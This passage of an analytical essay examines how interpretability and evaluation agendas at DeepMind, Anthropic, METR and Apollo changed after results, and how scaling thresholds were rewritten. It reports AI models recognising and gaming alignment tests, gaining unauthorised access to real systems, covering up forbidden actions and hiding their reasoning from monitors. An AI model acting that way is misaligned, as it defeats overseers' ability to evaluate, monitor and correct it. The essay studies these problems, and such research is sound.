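This result is much weaker evidence for the earlier justifications. In the 2022 argument for auditing, someone reads a model's internals and discovers that it is deceptive. In this experiment, the researchers pushed the activations in one direction and watched the model's behaviour from outside. The DeepMind team classed this as using internals for control, with little understanding. Nanda said the long effort to understand models almost completely had been useless for this problem.

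The team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract concept such as being tested, but they did no better than the simple subtraction. The team recalled this prediction only after seeing the result, but people seldom invent predictions that make their own past work look worse.

A defender of the older agenda could reply that Anthropic had people who knew how to manipulate activations only because it had funded ambitious interpretability for years. That may be true, but it is a claim about training researchers, who could perhaps have learned to subtract two lists of activations for less money.

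### Honest revision, or new work for old skills?

Dan Hendrycks, who had proposed the form for existential risk, thanked Nanda for the announcement and added, "Most people pivot quietly." But he also thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had left it out of an earlier list of research problems for that reason. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for keeping the approach dominant for so long.

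Much of the record supports the charitable reading. The team made a prediction that could fail, reported that it had failed, and stopped most of the work that depended on it. The team readily agreed that its new programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and said it didn't care what anyone called the team. It also conceded that it was giving up in a strictly technical sense.

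The less charitable reading starts from the team's question, which was how researchers with a background in mechanistic interpretability could have the most impact. That question takes the researchers and their skills as given. Someone who began with the risk from advanced AI might have asked whether the world needed a group with those skills at all. The team then found that the skills "transfer well" to many important problems, a conclusion it would likely have reached whether or not it was true. The team also admits that it doesn't reason from first principles before every project.

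The order of the team's reasoning counts in its favour. Nanda says the team first selects problems that matter for the outcome, then those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and finally those it can study on today's models. Fit is a legitimate reason at the second stage, provided that the first stage really excludes some work the team would enjoy, as it seems to have done with SAEs. In the announcement, the team also suggests that readers whose projects don't draw on the strengths of interpretability should perhaps do something else.

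One test of whether a justification is a rationalization is whether refuting it changes the work. By that test, the old case for SAEs wasn't a rationalization at DeepMind, or had stopped being one by 2025. The broader belief that these researchers are best employed on problems close to their existing skills hasn't been tested as hard. It would be if simple methods that ignore a model's internals kept working best on the problems the team now chooses. Nobody outside the team can say what it would do then, but in the shutdown case, the team stopped investigating once reading the model's written reasoning was enough to explain what happened.

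### Amodei's goal for 2027

Anthropic had set a more ambitious target. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Few theories of impact come with a date. Because this one does, readers can ask whether the work is on schedule.

Amodei also made a forecast in the same essay, separate from the goal. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". Nobody can judge that forecast until between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that even if researchers knew every concept and every circuit in a model, a gap would remain between the theory and its practical value. As a first step towards closing it, one group at Anthropic had planted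 a fault in a model and asked others to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability far more widely. In a 19 October update to its safety roadmap, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses alignment, and that every recent system card, the document that accompanies a new model, included evidence from it. This is progress towards practical use, but it doesn't show that interpretability reliably detects most problems.

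To show reliability, researchers would have to plant many different faults in many models and measure what share of the faults auditors find without knowing what to look for. Anthropic had done some similar work, testing its arguments about alignment on models deliberately given flaws. In the October update, it conceded that it had done this less extensively than intended, and it retired the goal that covered the work while it considered which alignment goals are most effective.

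Then the agenda itself changed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused primarily on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

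The reasons Lindsey gives first are about AI models, not the failure of the old approach. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's.

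The shift might even help with the 2027 goal of detecting problems, since catching misbehaviour as it happens is closer to that goal than cataloguing every feature. But some of the new work begins only after people know that something has gone wrong, and explaining a known incident is different from, and probably easier than, finding a problem that nobody suspects.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have declared the goal met or abandoned. The deadline, "by 2027", is a few weeks away if it means the start of the year and over a year away if it means the end. The words "reliably", "most" and "problems" are even more open to interpretation. Because Amodei didn't name a test in 2025, a generous judge could soon call the goal met based on how much the company uses the tools, while a strict one could wait indefinitely for a detection rate.

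### The argument over pragmatism in 2026

DeepMind's new approach also drew critics. In 2026, one of them distinguished between learning something true about how a model works and improving a practical result such as a monitor's accuracy. Pragmatic researchers hope to do both. The critic expected practical results to become the main goal, because an improved number is easy to show to other people. Researchers would then do the extra work of studying a model's internals, get worse results than easier methods that ignore them, and have no time left for science.

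The critic's example was a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary words. Its developers acknowledge that it could describe things the activations don't contain. If it describes a model as thinking about being tested, a safety team can't be sure the description is true. No one can trace which part of the activations led to which words, either. The critic concluded that such tools may fail by both standards, and that researchers should commit to one.

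*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains a partial answer, since a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. The team admits that the colleagues also had a dataset containing the suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The critic could fairly say that some people passed the test without understanding the model.

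A friendlier reviewer, writing in April 2026, endorsed the change of direction but saw a gap in it. Researchers who work hard at a proxy task may get better at the task and no better at the real goal. The DeepMind team's main advice is to keep looking for ways the two could diverge, but the reviewer asked how anyone would know when they had. Sonnet 4.5 shows why this is hard to know, because Anthropic's alignment tests were a proxy that had stopped working. The score of exactly 0 percent was suspiciously good, which gave the researchers a reason to investigate. If the model had recognised only some of the tests and scored 3 percent, the result might have looked like ordinary progress.

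Ambitious interpretability also kept its defenders. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a young science that will bear fruit "in both expected and unexpected ways" and expresses confidence that people can build the tools they need. But it also names specific capabilities, such as understanding how a model's representations form and tracing problems to their root causes. Goodfire sells interpretability, so its optimism is weaker evidence than its arguments. The same is true, to some degree, of every researcher quoted here on the value of their own field.

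The best new argument for looking inside models is that they are writing down less of what they think, a change Lindsey describes. DeepMind's advice to begin with simple methods relied partly on reading what models write as they reason, which the team had found remarkably powerful. That method becomes less effective as models write down less. Evan Hubinger replied to Segerie in 2023 that a deceptive model need not put its deception into words, and his point looks stronger now than it did then. But the argument supports any method that reads internals, including simple linear probes, and gives no special support to reverse-engineering the whole model.

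### Purposes broad enough to survive anything

Groups whose stated purpose stayed the same after bad results are harder to find, partly because short statements of purpose are too general for a result to contradict. Anthropic's *Research* page describes the interpretability team in one line: "Studies how large language models work internally as a foundation for AI safety." The team has moved away from an agenda that was, in Lindsey's words, "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". The one-line description fits the old agenda and the new one equally well, so an unchanged statement of purpose isn't evidence that a team ignored its results.

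The stated case for SAEs, by contrast, has narrowed. In the exchange with Marks, Nanda recalled the initial hopes as "finding unknown unknowns but also representing them crisply and ideally a complete decomposition". In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues defended only the first of these three hopes, arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know but are "especially powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts".

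This could be a retreat to whatever claims critics haven't yet challenged. But it also explains a pattern in the evidence, since the tests where SAEs did worse than other methods, such as recognising harmful requests, mostly began with a concept researchers had already chosen. DeepMind's team had reached much the same view, and credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Anthropic has continued to use SAEs for exploration. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on how the company examined its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

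Simpler methods also do well at discovery. Marks pointed out that searching the training data by meaning had worked well in a game where auditors looked for a model's hidden goal. Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to match SAEs at spotting misleading cues. Anyone who now justifies SAEs as a tool for discovery should be able to point to something important that an SAE found and a simple search of the same data did not.

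## Who is supposed to act on the results of AI evaluations?

In most accounts, the company that built the model is supposed to act. An evaluation lowers risk in this way only if it finds a danger, someone with the authority to respond learns of the result, and they then do something they would not have done otherwise. Evaluators mostly control only the first of these steps. If a later one fails, the evaluation may still be good science.

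The route from evaluations to impact is easier to check than most of those proposed for interpretability, because companies have published rules for how they will act on evaluation results. By late 2026, they had results to apply those rules to.

### If the audit finds something

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented on Nanda's 2022 list that auditing a trained model did not have a great explanation for how it would lead to a good outcome. If the audit shows that the model is fine, the model would have been fine without the audit. If it shows that the model would kill everyone, the developer holds it back, and another developer releases one that kills everyone.

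Shah saw one solution, which was to gain time by showing everyone else the evidence. This works only if people were uncertain about the risk, the tools produce evidence that convinces most of them, and the extra time changes the outcome. Using the same tools during training seemed to require only that the model would otherwise become deceptive and that the tools would prevent it. Shah added that the probabilities of the conditions matter as well as their number. If each condition has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones hold, three will all hold about 51 percent of the time, while two at 50 percent each will both hold only 25 percent of the time.

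Other readers disagreed about what would happen after a bad result. One thought that a company ahead of its rivals could try again and warn them that a particular way of training kept producing unsafe models. Another replied that a developer who doesn't understand the failure will probably repeat it when training a new model, so an audit is most useful to developers who are already doing well and want a final check. A third doubted that companies would heed any warning short of a clear, workable plan to kill many people, and feared they would train the model until the auditing tool no longer detected a problem.

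In March 2023 Shah wrote that the original comment had undersold auditing. If other developers know that a company audits its models deeply, they worry less that it will release something dangerous, and so have less reason to race against it. Shah had no strong opinion about the size of this effect. In this argument, the rival developers are the ones who act on the audit, and it can do good even when it finds nothing, which the original comment had ruled out.

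### Apollo's conditions

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and dangerous capabilities, specified early on who would act on its results. Its *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes developers who would hold back or retrain a model, regulators who would compel them to, and policymakers and members of the public who might take the problem seriously after a demonstration of, say, superhuman hacking. It also offers an answer to Shah's dilemma. A developer who can detect misalignment before release can try one alignment technique, test the result and try another, so alignment no longer has to work the first time. Apollo concedes the weakness Shah's readers had found, which is that auditors can say a model is unsafe but usually can't say how to fix it.

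The document is unusual in listing what would make auditing a poor use of people's time. One assumption is that regulations will demand independent audits, and another is that they will require specific actions after particular results. In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, and companies decided whether to follow them. If recommendations don't lead to action, Apollo wrote, "there is not much point in doing audits". Readers can hold Apollo to that statement. It shows that people at Apollo had thought about who would need to act, though not why any of them went into auditing.

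One researcher asked an online forum for comments on a theory of impact for a "currently chosen research path". The researcher planned to measure how well different alignment techniques work while holding everything else about the models constant, so that people could see who was really making progress. The measurements would help set priorities in research, funding and governance. The researcher didn't name a particular funder, company or regulator, and the only person who replied found the plan too abstract to comment on.

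The plan did not name anyone to act on the results, but this omission is common and is weak evidence of rationalization. People who are protecting a project seldom ask strangers to criticise it, and the word "currently" suggests that the choice was still open. A more practical problem with the plan was that a graph of progress in alignment is useful only if it measures alignment.

### When a safety score measures capability

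*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks followed their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the amount of computing power used to train the models.

Suppose a hypothetical safety benchmark correlated with general capability at r = 0.9. A straight-line fit to capability would then account for 81 percent (r²) of the variation in safety scores. A company could raise its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research, and present the improvement as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They propose that safety research should aim at goals that can be measured separately from general improvement.

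A benchmark can fail this standard and still measure something people want. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit, whatever the cause. But if the benchmark was built to guide safety research, failing the standard weakens its builder's theory of impact, because developers would have raised the score anyway. The finding applies differently to tests of dangerous capabilities. Scores on a hacking test should rise with general capability, and if stronger models did no better, something would be wrong with the test. A high score on such a test is a warning, so no company will be tempted to advertise it as a safety achievement.

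Capability tests fail when models become too good for them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the company's report, notes that on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated that risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction. A model that recognises a test can also make a behavioural score meaningless, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

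### Findings that were already in the file

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as the tests required, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in its system cards.

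Evaluators had found the danger, and the company knew about it, had published it, and had full authority over its own models. It announced changes to its practices a month after reporting the break-ins. That is quick for a response to an incident but late for a response to an evaluation that preceded the incident. But a system card records dozens of tendencies, and an engineer who reads that a model sometimes pursues a task recklessly wouldn't know from that to check the network settings of a contractor's test environment.

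The incidents also went unnoticed for a while. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz points out that the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic discovered the intrusions only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. When AI agents run this many tests, somebody has to be assigned to look at what happened. Theories of impact for evaluations usually assume that whoever runs a test will do this.

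### What a result triggers

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document that it has revised many times. The version that took effect on 8 July sets out four thresholds and the company's plan for each.

| If Anthropic's models could… | Anthropic plans to… |
|---|---|
| significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | maintain or improve its present protections, including filters on harmful requests, controls on access and rewards for finding weaknesses |
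| stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and give policymakers recommendations for early detection |
| carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | describe their capabilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports |
| fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, assess alignment systematically and publish Risk Reports with outside review |

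The first two rows contain real measures that cost money and annoy customers. None of the rows is an unconditional promise to stop, though earlier versions had one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

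Version 3.0 replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promises to follow its industry recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Its reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. This is nearly the objection Shah raised in a 2022 blog comment, that someone else would release the dangerous model.

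The policy also ties its thresholds only loosely to tests, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. No such score triggers anything by itself. The threshold for research is a judgement that models could replace all the company's research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the rate of progress. Doubling is a demanding standard, because it means making two normal years of progress in one. If computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows ninefold, so at the doubled rate it would grow 9² = 81 times in a year.

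### Thresholds rewritten

The thresholds moved after results came in, but the order of events doesn't prove that the results caused the change.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the research threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. It wrote a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. That it volunteered the work the rule would have required suggests it was not only trying to escape the rule, although it replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

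In April, Anthropic clarified an ambiguous phrase in the new threshold, which could have meant doubling either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. The company said it had meant the progress of AI. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, so this reading makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the substance.

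In May Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz thinks the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other ways it might help. He considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about relying on it exclusively. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the revised threshold, though it already treated the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capabilities in advance.

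Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model hasn't but seems plainly dangerous. On this account, evaluations still inform decisions, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far mostly made good ones about what to release. But the idea of agreeing in advance that a certain result will lead to a certain action has failed. Mowshowitz gives the reason for wanting such agreements: "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases".

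As an easy safeguard, a company that rewrites a threshold could keep judging new models by the old wording as well, and publish both verdicts. Readers would then know whether the change had altered the verdict on any model, which they currently have to guess.

Even when a developer honours a threshold, the safeguards it triggers can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, and the company raised its past estimate of that risk as a result. Anthropic had adopted these protections because of a judgement about what its models could do, but it had not noticed earlier that part of them wasn't working.

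The best case for the pathway also comes from biology. In October 2026 Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, and wrote that its models have very strong biological safeguards because the company had seen worrying results in trials of how much the models help users. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement. Amodei was an interested party in the middle of an argument, but he named a test, a result, a decision-maker and an action that customers can see for themselves.

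### The theory that outlived the promise

Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had given several reasons to doubt Anthropic. One was that its new scaling policy dropped the commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's "basic theory of change that we have held for many years". This theory is the "race to the top", the idea that Anthropic raises the standard for everyone by showing that a company at the frontier can build AI responsibly.

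The commitment changed while the theory of change stayed the same. This could be consistent, since a company can set an example by publishing detailed reports as well as by promising to pause. GovAI credits frameworks like Anthropic's with serving as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If so, the example reached legislators, who can bind all developers at once. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now draw a different lesson from the example. They concluded that companies' safety commitments are worth nothing, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. A theory of change that fits both a binding promise and its withdrawal gives little reason to choose one over the other.

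Anthropic did revise the reasoning behind the policy itself openly, stating that the new version departs from the old one and explaining why. This is better than most rewritten statements of purpose in the history of interpretability, and critics can dispute the specific claim that pausing alone would make the world less safe.

Apollo had less to revise because it never relied on voluntary promises and had warned in 2023 that recommendations without authority would not be enough. Its theory roughly predicted that promises would be weaker without regulation. But by Apollo's own standard, weaker promises also make its work less valuable until regulators give such recommendations authority. Its website still has the November 2023 version of its theory of change.

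### Assessors inside the company

If companies judge their own models by thresholds they can rewrite, an obvious remedy is to have outsiders evaluate the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this most often. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Internal use matters because holding a model back from the public does not reduce the risk it poses inside the company. Anthropic, for example, kept its most capable model of last summer for internal use only.

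Outside review has had at least some effect on what companies write. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. The second version took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

The review of the August report was more critical. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review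 but redacted nothing.

That matters for any theory of impact that depends on the report. Each new model weakens the part of the argument that relies on capability limits. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the same methods could keep producing the answer "low" after it is no longer true.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced closer access for six METR staff, who would get company laptops, desks and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their reports but can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

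The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement doesn't trigger any action automatically, because under the scaling policy Anthropic determines whether a model has met the research threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported to the public that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. Readers could easily mistake that for the doubling in the policy, which compares progress with what would have happened without much help from AI.

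A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the new terms. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This may well be a good reason, but it is in tension with Shah's 2023 addition, that audits help because they reassure rivals. Anthropic has to hide the evidence from those same rivals, so they must trust METR's conclusions without seeing it.

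In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The terms announced in October answered part of the criticism, since Anthropic can no longer block publication, but they did not address the objection about authority. By contrast, a bank can't dismiss its examiner, who works for a regulator that can punish the bank.

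Apollo's 2023 document had already warned that auditors who depend on a few large customers have an incentive to flatter them, and recommended that regulators choose the auditors. In November 2026 OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Apollo was one of the four, along with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. On 3 December Reuters reported a White House announcement that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those commitments are also voluntary. Anthropic has moved slightly towards Apollo's recommendation by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, approve the company's choice of reviewers and request reviews itself. According to Mowshowitz,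 the trust had not requested one for the August report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, with the lowest as a baseline for every frontier developer and the next level soon for the most advanced. It also warns that audits could become a checkbox exercise. Higher levels would give more confidence in auditors' findings, but they would do little to stop a company from carrying on despite those findings. Someone with the power to stop the company would have to act.

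### Time horizons

Some evaluations may work through people their designers didn't have in mind. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Evaluators give a model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes. In a simple version, the chance of completing a task of length t is

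P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at four hours and β at 1, a model would complete half of all four-hour tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of those that take a person sixteen hours. The measure stood at about an hour for the best public models in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks.

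A number like this isn't tied to any particular decision-maker. It doesn't measure any specific danger, and a company could not sensibly promise to pause at 30 hours. Yet METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on time-horizon estimates that METR had not collected for that review to assess Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage. In Dafoe's terms, the estimates were an asset that someone already had when a decision came up.

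This is encouraging for people who think that uses for a good measurement can be found later, but it is a small case. METR both made the measure and used it, so no outside decision-maker had to discover its value, and METR may have expected this use from the start. The evidence would be stronger if someone at Anthropic or in a government could point to a decision that would have gone differently without the number.
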